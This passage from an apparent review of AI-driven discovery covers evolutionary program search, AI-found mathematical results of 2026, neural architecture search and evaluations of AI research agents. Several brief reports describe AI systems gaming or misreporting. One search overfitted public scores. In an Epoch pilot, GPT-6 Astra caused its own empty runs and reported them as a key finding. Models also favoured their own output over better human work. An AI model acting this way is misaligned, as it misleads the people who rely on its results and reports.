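Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling on six. This is good evidence that elaborate search adds little at this budget, although ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. It is weaker evidence about AlphaEvolve. None of the $20 searches reached even the earlier record on sums and differences of sets or on the kissing number (how many equal spheres can touch a central one), where the gap was widest. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so the gap does not show that its search algorithm was better.

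In *DeltaEvolve*, Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026) removed parts of an AlphaEvolve-style system. When they hid the scores from the model but still showed it the best programs, performance barely changed. When they showed it randomly chosen programs with their scores, performance fell on all five tasks, in one case from 2.642 to 1.429. They conclude that the model learns mainly by imitating good examples.

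This seems to conflict with the success of sequential sampling, which also ignores scores when it chooses examples. The two studies used different models and had no tasks in common. One possible explanation is that Gideoni and colleagues' model was strong enough to write good programs for their problems without good examples, but neither study tests this.

### The retrieval objection

Many critics say that a language model only retrieves ideas from its training data. A model may have retrieved its methods, but it cannot have retrieved an answer that nobody had found, which is why Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite their new records as clear evidence of discovery. Later systems could in principle copy AlphaEvolve's published answers, but the Gemini 2.5 models that Gideoni and colleagues used had training data only up to January 2025, several months before those answers appeared.

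Retrieval of methods is harder to rule out, and several results are consistent with it. Repeated sampling often does as well as evolution, which suggests that the model could already produce the useful ideas without it. The winning Zarankiewicz programs use familiar techniques, such as shifted patterns and local repair. Hints in the prompt also improve results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing suggests putting larger circles in the middle and names a suitable optimization package. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

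The usual reply is that much human invention also recombines known ideas. Boden counts such recombination as a type of creativity. The turbojet passes Arthur's test for a radically novel technology, although compressors and turbines existed before it. So even if a model retrieves every part of a program, the combination can be a new kind of design.

This reply is correct, but it does not show that models can find a principle people have never used. The closest case here is the symmetry in FunSearch's cap-set program, and people had to read the code to notice it. To find out how much of a winning program a model retrieved from its training data, researchers would have to search that data for each of the program's ideas, and AI companies rarely publish it.

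### What people still supply

In all these systems, a person chooses the problem, the starting program and the score. How the person states the problem can matter more than the search. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three cheaper methods improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and make it easier to optimize. On the rewritten problem, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

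The starting program can contain years of research that the search does not have to repeat. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (Lou, Luo and Meng, 2026) started from a leading published method for dividing a map into regions that follow different statistical patterns, and evolved a version that beat it.

The score takes the most care to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. A score that looks sound can still mislead. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored four systems' coding-contest programs on hidden tests and found that two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score while losing 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests.

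In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) let language models write the scores as well. Their system evolves solvers for 3-SAT, a puzzle that requires setting true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds. To compare scores, they measured the largest puzzle size at which a solver succeeded more than half the time. The starting solver reached 453 variables. When the score was the share of 320-variable puzzles solved, the search did not improve on 453, probably because the starting solver was already good at the smaller size. A formula written by an expert led to 2,560 variables in one run and only 640 in another. A weighted vote that combined the expert's formula with many model-written scores led to 1,280. People chose the measure used to rank the results.

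## AI-generated mathematics and science

In most fields, somebody has to invent a score before a search can begin, but mathematicians can already score a proof by whether it is valid. Once the proof is written in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can decide this. In 2026, AI systems settled many famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Some of these results contain new ideas, while others come from applying a known technique more persistently than people had. Matrix multiplication shows this difference well, because researchers have tracked progress on it with a single number since 1969, and AI has contributed both a small refinement and a very large advance.

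### Forty-eight multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications, because each of the *n*² entries in the answer is a sum of *n* products. For 2-by-2 matrices that is eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. It multiplies sums and differences of entries, then adds and subtracts the seven results to get the answer.

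Saving one multiplication in eight matters because the entries can be matrices. A program can cut a large matrix into four blocks, apply the identity to the blocks, and do the same inside each block. Doubling the size then multiplies the work by seven instead of the ordinary method's eight, so the work for *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n* to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807. An identity that multiplies *k*-by-*k* matrices with *r* products gives a power of log_*k* *r*. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach.

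Two rounds of Strassen's identity multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 49 products. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48, for matrices of complex numbers. That lowers the power from log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807 to log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792. On a matrix with 1,024 rows it would save about 10% of the multiplications. (In 1970 Abraham Waksman had got down to 46, but only for entries that give the same product in either order. Blocks do not, so his identity does not work recursively.)

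AlphaEvolve's identity was far from the record for the exponent, which was already about 2.3713. To beat that with 4-by-4 blocks, it would have had to cut the number of products from 49 to 26. The record came from much more elaborate identities, which save work only on matrices far too large for any computer.

### From 2.3713 to 9/4

Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered the exponent to about 2.3755 in 1990. Their successors started from the same identity and improved the *laser method*, Strassen's technique for extracting matrix products from such identities. By 2024 they had lowered the exponent to 2.371339, a reduction of 0.004 in 34 years. François Le Gall, one of these successors, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that such gains were "extremely difficult to obtain".

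Researchers had also proved limits on this approach. According to the open-problem listing *Matrix Multiplication*, the standard analysis of Coppersmith and Winograd's identity cannot bring the exponent below 2.3725, and even broad generalizations cannot bring it below about 2.3078.

In late September 2026 OpenAI reported an exponent below 2.258, and on 2 October it reported 9/4, or 2.25. Its proof started from the multiplication of polynomials. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, rebuilds the argument in an explicit form, and the central trick is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose a polynomial *A* with two coefficients has to be multiplied by four others, *P*₁ to *P*₄, also with two coefficients each. Three multiplications are enough:

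1. Form *P*₁ − *zP*₂, *P*₂ − *zP*₃ and *P*₃ − *zP*₄. Multiplying by *z* only shifts the coefficients along by one place.
2. Multiply each of the three by *A*.
3. Shift the second result by one place and the third by two, and add all three together. The middle terms cancel, which leaves *AP*₁ − *z*³*AP*₄.
4. Read off *AP*₁, which occupies the first three places. Subtract it from the first result to get *AP*₂, and recover the others in the same way.

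This saves nothing yet, because the three encoded polynomials have nine coefficients in total and the original four had eight. With more polynomials, however, there is a gap of zeros between the two products that survive in step 3. OpenAI's construction uses this gap to hold part of another product. In Pass's general version, *c* multiplications give *c* + 2 results, and each encoded polynomial is only one coefficient longer than before.

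Pass then repeats the trick in many variables, which multiplies the saving, and turns the result into an identity for blocks of matrices, like Strassen's. The power comes as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/*c*)

At *c* = 10 this is 2.367, already better than the 2024 record, and at *c* = 100 it is 2.261. As *c* grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the value approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

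OpenAI's original proof showed that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one. Within a month, Pass had published an explicit algorithm, and so had Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Another group proved that arguments of this type cannot lower the exponent below 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Their result left open whether another approach could.

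On 24 November OpenAI proved that no faster algorithm exists. If one did, it could be used to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4, although many researchers had expected it to be 2.

### The size of the jump

AI Impacts' formula compares the improvement with the earlier rate of progress. From 1990 to 2024 the exponent fell by about 0.00012 a year. At that rate, the drop of 0.1213 from the 2024 record to 9/4 would have taken about 990 years, and it took two. The answer changes a great deal with the starting date:

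| Period used for the earlier rate | Exponent at the start | Average fall per year | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–2024 | 2.8074 | 0.0079 | 13 years |
| 1990–2024 | 2.3755 | 0.00012 | about 990 years |
| 2020–2024 | 2.37286 | 0.00038 | about 320 years |

The record did not move between 1990 and 2010, so a rate based on those years would make the discontinuity infinite. On AI Impacts' scale, the jump is substantial for every period in the table and large for two of them. The 1969 figure is much smaller because its period includes the 1970s and 1980s, when people had several new ideas and the exponent fell by more than 0.4. The other two figures come from comparing a new idea with the refinement of an old one, which we would expect to bring slower progress. The jump can safely be described as far above the recent trend, but not as a thousand years of progress.

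Whether there was a jump depends on the metric as much as on the period. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it would be faster only on impractically large matrices. There was no jump if progress is measured by the time a real computer needs.

### New ideas with small gains

On 5 October 2026, three days after the 9/4 proof, another result showed that a new idea may bring only a tiny gain in speed. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps, and decades of research had improved on it too little to lower the exponent. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) present an algorithm that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps and credit its discovery to Anthropic's model Claude. For a million numbers, the lower exponent alone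 saves about 1% of the steps. It would halve them only for a list of about 10^376 numbers, and the fixed overhead is again enormous.

Researchers already knew how to turn 3SUM into a problem about two long, thin matrices where only some entries of their product matter. Ordinary fast multiplication calculates the whole product. Claude's algorithm follows a method that Coppersmith published in 1982, but skips every branch of the recursion that doesn't contribute to a wanted entry. This saves work only if the wanted entries share most of their branches, which they do because of the identity that Coppersmith borrowed from Arnold Schönhage.

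Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. The idea of skipping branches therefore already existed, and Claude's contribution was to find an old identity for which it works and to show that it does. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) still calls the step surprising, because researchers normally use matrix multiplication as a black box and rarely gain anything by working with its internals.

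The consequences were much larger than the speed-up. Researchers had spent years proving that if 3SUM, or a related problem about shortest paths, had a faster algorithm, then dozens of other problems would too. They took this as evidence that all of those problems were hard. After the discovery, the same proofs gave faster algorithms for many of them. AI Impacts' formula cannot measure any of this because the exponent had never moved from 2, so the earlier rate of progress was zero.

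*The Mathocalypse* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October, describes an even smaller gain. One of the results is a way to multiply two *n*-digit numbers in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. In the new step count, the logarithm is raised to a power of about 0.9999999999999.

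By contrast, AI-assisted searches for elliptic curves of high rank produced a large discontinuity without any new principle. Elliptic curves are equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and a curve's *rank* is the number of independent solutions of infinite order needed to generate all its rational solutions, apart from a finite set. Between August and November 2026, the searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that they used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Elkies reached 28 that year, and the record did not rise to 29 until 2024. At that rate of one step in 18 years, three more steps would have taken 54 years, but they took about two. The discontinuity is therefore about 52 years, four times the lowest figure for matrix multiplication.

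### What mathematicians thought was new

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced the first AI result that impressed many mathematicians for its own sake, disproving a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid was close to the best arrangement anyone knew, and he conjectured that the number could grow only barely faster than *n*. OpenAI explains that the model constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

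Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the proof innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, which looks like what Boden calls combinational creativity. Quanta adds that people improved on the result within weeks. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, called the proof the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026).

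The Jacobian counterexample is easier to examine because it fits on three lines. The conjecture held that if a map uses polynomials to send each point to another, and can be undone near every point, it can be undone as a whole. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional map for which this is false. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) notes that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

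Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating one determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and substituting three points, which the map sends to the same point. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao notes that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, while a general map of this size has only 120 adjustable coefficients in each of its three components. He therefore thinks a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the counterexample.

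Mathematicians have since worked out most of the reason why the counterexample works. A cubic polynomial with three different roots is the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, depending on which root belongs to the linear factor. The map that multiplies the two factors sends three different pairs to the same cubic. A small change cannot swap the roots, so nearby pairs have different products. The last step is to restrict this map to a three-dimensional slice that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify that such a slice exists but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. The counterexample is better understood than the Princeton radio chips, which people could not explain, but less well understood than the gravitational-wave detectors, which they could mostly explain.

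The Unique Games proof, also part of the October release, was even stranger. The conjecture is about problems that involve satisfying many constraints at once. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarizes it roughly as the claim that even a poor approximate solution to such a problem can be extremely hard to find. Proofs in this area usually store each possible answer in a redundant code, so that testing a few symbols can detect errors. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the AI had invented a "completely new bizarre code" by "some crazy recursive construction", rather than using either of the two codes specialists would expect. Moshkovitz also found the paper almost unreadable without help from an AI, and still thinks a more natural proof may exist.

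These results weaken the objection that language models only retrieve what people have written. Much of the literature on matrix multiplication predicted an exponent of 2. Aaronson lists another result, about building quantum operations using a classical oracle, that was the opposite of what most experts expected. A model that repeated the prevailing view would have got both wrong. A model that got them right could still have retrieved most of its techniques, and the 3SUM algorithm, which modifies a method from 1982, suggests that this sometimes happens.

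### What cheap exact checking does

A proof checker accepts any valid proof, however odd it looks. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the apparent proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for the checker Lean. No person could read that much code, but Lean can check it without anyone reading it. Thompson's tone detector was much smaller, but engineers needed laboratory work to verify it.

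Checking proofs in Lean also catches errors that experts might take months to notice. OpenAI warned that the results it had not checked this way might contain mistakes, and Maier reports that the company withdrew three of them in October because of a sign error.

A checker verifies the proof, but a person has to read the formal statement to make sure it expresses the theorem people care about. That is far less work than reading the proof. For the 9/4 theorem, the statement is a short file that defines which operations an algorithm may use and how to count them. Maier noticed that the file leaves out division, which OpenAI's written theorem allows. The difference is harmless in infinite number systems, where Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not affect the exponent. A more serious mismatch could let a proof pass without establishing the intended theorem, just as GenProg's tests accepted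 an empty list as sorted.

Learning only whether a proof is valid gives a search little guidance, because a proof with one false step fails just as nonsense does. Checking helps most when a system can break a proof into smaller claims and test each one, but something still has to suggest claims worth testing. Proof checkers have existed for decades, so they alone cannot explain the results of 2026. The main change was in the language models that propose the steps. Even these models often fail. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. Nobody has published a full list of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

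In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. A computer can easily confirm that the genes are in a database and do not match any family already described. It cannot confirm what the enzymes do, and in early October their function was still unknown. The agents found a candidate quickly without an exact test of function, so discovery does not require one. Finding out what the candidate does still takes laboratory work, as it does for new materials.

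The enzyme case also differs from design search in a more basic way, because evolution produced the system and the agents recognized it in existing data. The case is better evidence that AI can find overlooked things than that it can invent new ones.

### Disputes over credit

Checking a proof does not establish where its ideas came from, which became a matter of dispute in September. OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but the company says that those prompts could not have influenced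 its model. Live Science reports both positions in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force. The stronger theorem makes it more believable that they had a productive method in September, but it is not evidence that OpenAI knew about the method.

The dispute over the enzymes is milder. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team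 cannot read them.

Similarity alone is weak evidence of copying, because people and AI systems often reach the same result at about the same time. On 23 November Anthropic proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar, although the proofs give different bounds.

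A rumour of a proof can also help a rival, even if it reveals none of the mathematics. On 11 September Dor Minzer, a leading expert on unique games, began to receive messages saying that OpenAI had a proof, and Quanta Magazine reports that three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. Knowing that a problem has a solution helps, as it did for the researchers who took Koza's targets from old patents. An AI company gains the same advantage when it hears that a mathematician is close to a proof.

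To settle either dispute, an outsider would need records of what the agents read and what instructions people gave them. Without those records, neither case is good evidence of how original AI search can be. The unit distance and matrix multiplication results are better evidence because there is no comparable dispute about them.

### Applying the tests

The 9/4 method passes the tuning test more clearly than the gravitational-wave detectors did, because a theorem limits how far anyone could have tuned the old method. The 3SUM algorithm also passes, since no adjustment would have changed the exponent of the standard method. The record elliptic curves do not pass. The test is hard to apply to the Jacobian map, which is only a list of coefficients but had no earlier counterexample to adjust.

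Whether the 9/4 method uses a new principle depends on how the principle is defined. Applying a small identity recursively dates from 1969, so if that is the principle, the method is no more radical than Watt's engine by Arthur's standard. If the principle is the source of the identity, the method is new. Aaronson takes this second view and calls the method "a completely different approach". According to Moshkovitz, the code in the Unique Games proof is at least a new structure.

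Mathematicians adopted the results quickly. Within seven weeks of the 3SUM announcement, one group had cut the explanation of the main step from 18 pages to 7, and Chan and colleagues had found a solution of about five pages that avoids matrix multiplication. Their solution also speeds up a family of related problems that the original approach could not handle. People can build on a theorem as soon as they understand it, without having to manufacture anything. But the identities behind the 9/4 method are useless at any size a computer can handle, so programmers who want faster matrix multiplication still have more to gain from small identities like Strassen's.

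## Search for better AI methods

Searches for better AI methods have mostly targeted a network's *architecture* (how its layers connect), its *optimizer* (the rule that adjusts its weights during training), and the tasks and feedback used to train it, rather than the matrix multiplication that takes up most of its computing time. Scoring a candidate properly would require training a full-sized model, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Almost every search therefore uses small models trained for a short time, on the assumption that the candidates that do best in these tests will also do best at full size.

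### Neural architecture search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one neural network to write descriptions of others. Their program trained each proposed network on small photographs and rewarded the first network according to the accuracy of its proposals. After 12,800 proposals, the search, which used 800 graphics processors, reached an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best comparable human design.

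A year later, Zoph, Le and two colleagues shrank the problem. Their new program designed only a small module, called a cell, and they stacked copies of it to make a full network. A cell had five blocks, and the program built each block in the same way:

1. Pick an input, either from one of the two previous cells or from an earlier block.
2. Pick a second input in the same way.
3. Pick an operation for the first input from a list of 13.
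4. Pick an operation for the second input from the same list.
5. Add the two results, or join them side by side.

This allows about 2 × 10^18 different cells. But the list contained only filters and other steps that people already used in image networks, so every cell is a rearrangement of familiar parts. With more copies of the cell, the resulting network, NASNet, reached 82.7% accuracy on the much larger ImageNet collection, 1.2 percentage points above the best human design, and needed 28% less computation.

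Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar asked how much of such gains came from the search itself. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), they compared random search with DARTS, a leading gradient method, in DARTS's design spaces. Random search did slightly better on a language task, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 55.5 against 55.7. On small photographs, its networks had an average error rate of 2.85%, against 2.76% for DARTS. Antoine Yang and two colleagues reported in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (2020) that many methods struggled to beat the average network in their own design space, and that training tricks mattered more than the choice of cell.

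People had put most of the knowledge into the list of operations and the way the cells stack, and nearly any combination of those parts works well. A search of this space is therefore unlikely to produce a bad design, but it can find only small improvements and no new kinds of design.

A language model can edit a network's code directly, so it does not need a fixed list of parts. Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models*, tried this but let the search change only layer widths. Even so, just 20 of 220 candidates passed the checks, because changing one layer's width breaks any layer that has to match it. The best one identified 31.1% of images correctly in a test with 100 categories, up from 25.0% at the start. Each network saw its training data only once, so the score may partly reflect how quickly a network starts to learn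 rather than how accurate it would become with more training.

### Learning methods from basic arithmetic

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave its search no ready-made building blocks such as layers or gradients. Each candidate is a short program with three parts: one sets up memory, one makes a prediction, and one updates the memory once the right answer is supplied. Each line applies a basic operation to numbers in memory, such as multiplying two vectors or taking a maximum. Every program starts empty, and an evolutionary algorithm then inserts or deletes lines, changes what they operate on, or rewrites a whole part at random.

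Good programs are sometimes as rare as one in 10^12 in this space, so random search is hopeless. Evolutionary search nevertheless reinvented small neural networks trained by gradient descent. The best evolved program distinguished two categories of small photographs with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for a standard linear method and 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. People who read the program recognized several known techniques, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over time. When training examples were scarce, the search found another way to add noise, and when training time was short, it found a learning rate that shrinks during training.

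These are rediscoveries, like Koza's ladder filter. They show that small steps can lead from an empty program to ideas that took people decades, at least when each candidate can be tested in a fraction of a second. The search did not reach the methods behind modern AI, and candidates for those can't be tested that quickly.

Some of the same researchers later started from a good design. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues evolved programs from AdamW, the usual optimizer for large models. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared. The evolved optimizer, Lion, keeps only one average, *m*. For a new gradient *g*, it calculates

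direction = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)

and then replaces *m* with 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*. Because it uses only the sign, every weight moves by the same amount, apart from a small pull towards zero. The team retested promising programs on larger and larger tasks to weed out those that worked only on small ones. They reported that Lion cut the computing needed for one image task by up to a factor of five, and Google adopted it for predicting clicks on search advertisements.

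Gains from new optimizers often shrink with scale, whether people or automated searches invent the optimizers. Wen, Hall and colleagues carefully tuned ten optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). The fastest, designed by people, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

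AlphaEvolve, the program-rewriting system described earlier, avoided the problem of scale by working on parts of Google's infrastructure that the company could measure directly. Novikov and colleagues report two main gains.

The first was in scheduling jobs across data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while it still has free processors wastes the processors, and the reverse is also true. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for choosing a machine. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory:

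score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free has *c* = *m* = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free has *m* = 0.1 and scores −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, whose free resources are in the same proportion as the job's needs. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and it had been in use for more than a year when the paper came out.

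The second gain was in the code that trains Gemini, Google's main AI model. A chip multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles that fit in its fast memory. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the tile sizes, which made the matrix multiplication routines 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routines had taken up about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a routine for attention, a central operation in language models, by 32%.

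This is the clearest case of an AI system making its own successors cheaper to train. Google adopted both results, but they are refinements of existing designs. The scheduler still ranks machines by a formula, the chip still multiplies tiles, and neither result changes what a model learns.

### New architectures and training rules

Other recent searches have tried to improve the models themselves. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-Arch, and *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) presents Genesys. Both systems use language models to propose and test architectures. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, from *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), searches for the rule a program uses to learn from rewards. Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej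 Karpathy released in 2026, lets a coding agent edit the training program of a small language model and keeps the changes that improve the model after five minutes of training.

| System | What it searched | Scale of the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | cheaper alternatives to standard attention | 1,773 experiments, on models of 20 million and then 340 million parameters | 106 designs that beat the baseline |
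| Genesys | whole language-model architectures | 1,162 designs, from 14 to 350 million parameters | best designs beat known ones on six of nine benchmarks |
| DiscoRL | the learning rule | 57 Atari games, later 103 environments | beat existing rules on Atari, and several on benchmarks it had not seen |
| Autoresearch | settings and code for training | small models trained for minutes | about 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a model twice as deep by 11% |

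Autoresearch's gains carried over to a larger model, but that model was still tiny. ASI-Arch and Genesys tested models only up to about 350 million parameters, and the largest open models have more than a thousand times as many. There is no public sign that a leading AI company has adopted any architecture from either system.

DiscoRL found the most original result in the table. Its rule is a neural network that determines what an agent predicts and how it updates. People usually define such predictions in advance, for example as the total reward the agent can expect. DiscoRL left some of them undefined, and the search found what was useful to predict. The search followed gradients, so small steps led to a new structure, as they did in topology optimization.

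### How well AI agents do research

In these systems, people still chose what to search and how to score it. An AI research agent could in principle take over those choices, and companies now publish figures on how much research their agents can do. One example is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the report estimates that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

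Success rates vary widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but at only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March doesn't reflect ability alone. It overstates the improvement if researchers learned to delegate only what agents do well, and understates it if they began delegating more ambitious tasks.

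These are mostly tasks that a person has already defined. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) noted that very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and that people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. In the search loop, agents had sped up coding and testing candidates much more than choosing the design space.

The research group Epoch AI tested that choice more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best method achieved 15% of the paper's gain. The test covered only one technique, and the bar was high, because a published method is usually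 one success among many failed ideas. A human researcher with the same budget might also have fallen short. Still, it is the most relevant test available.

In another Epoch project, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch staff's own work. They found that the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models being tested. A design search whose evaluator had this fault would discard good designs.

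The November round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, covered newer models, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses would particularly hurt a search for new kinds of design, because a program that stops at its first decent attempt stays near its starting point, and one that overrates its own output will select the wrong candidates.

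METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness. It asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did much better on coding, where a computer can check the answer.

In mathematics, by contrast, AI systems did produce new ideas in 2026. One likely reason for the difference is that a strange proof is easy to check, while a strange training method might need a large run before anyone knows whether it works. Even then, the run may fail only because its settings were wrong.

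### Looking for another transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, was introduced in 2017 by eight researchers, most of them at Google. Earlier language models usually read a text one word at a time and carried forward a summary of what came before. A transformer uses attention, which lets it relate each word directly to other words, so a chip can process a whole training text at once.

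No publicly known advance on this scale has come from automated search. The closest attempts started from the transformer. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) reports an evolved variant that matched the original's translation quality with 37.6% fewer parameters, but later models mostly kept the human design.

Limited design spaces and small tests partly explain this. NASNet's list of 13 operations did not include attention, so its search could not have produced a transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared transformers with the older networks at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing. Most of the other improvements they tested showed little such growth. Suppose a new architecture only equals the old one in a small test, but its advantage doubles with every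 hundredfold increase in computing. In a run a million times larger, the old architecture would need eight times as much computing to match it, but a search that ranks candidates by the small test would rate the two equally.

AI companies may have found more than they have published. A company that discovered a better architecture would have good reason to keep it secret, and its competitors might not hear of it for years. METR had unusual access to Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the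 redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress.

METR published the conclusion that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This makes it unlikely that, as of October, AI at Anthropic had secretly invented something as important as the transformer without human help. The conclusion doesn't rule out a major idea that people and AI developed together, and it doesn't cover other companies.

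### How new the methods are

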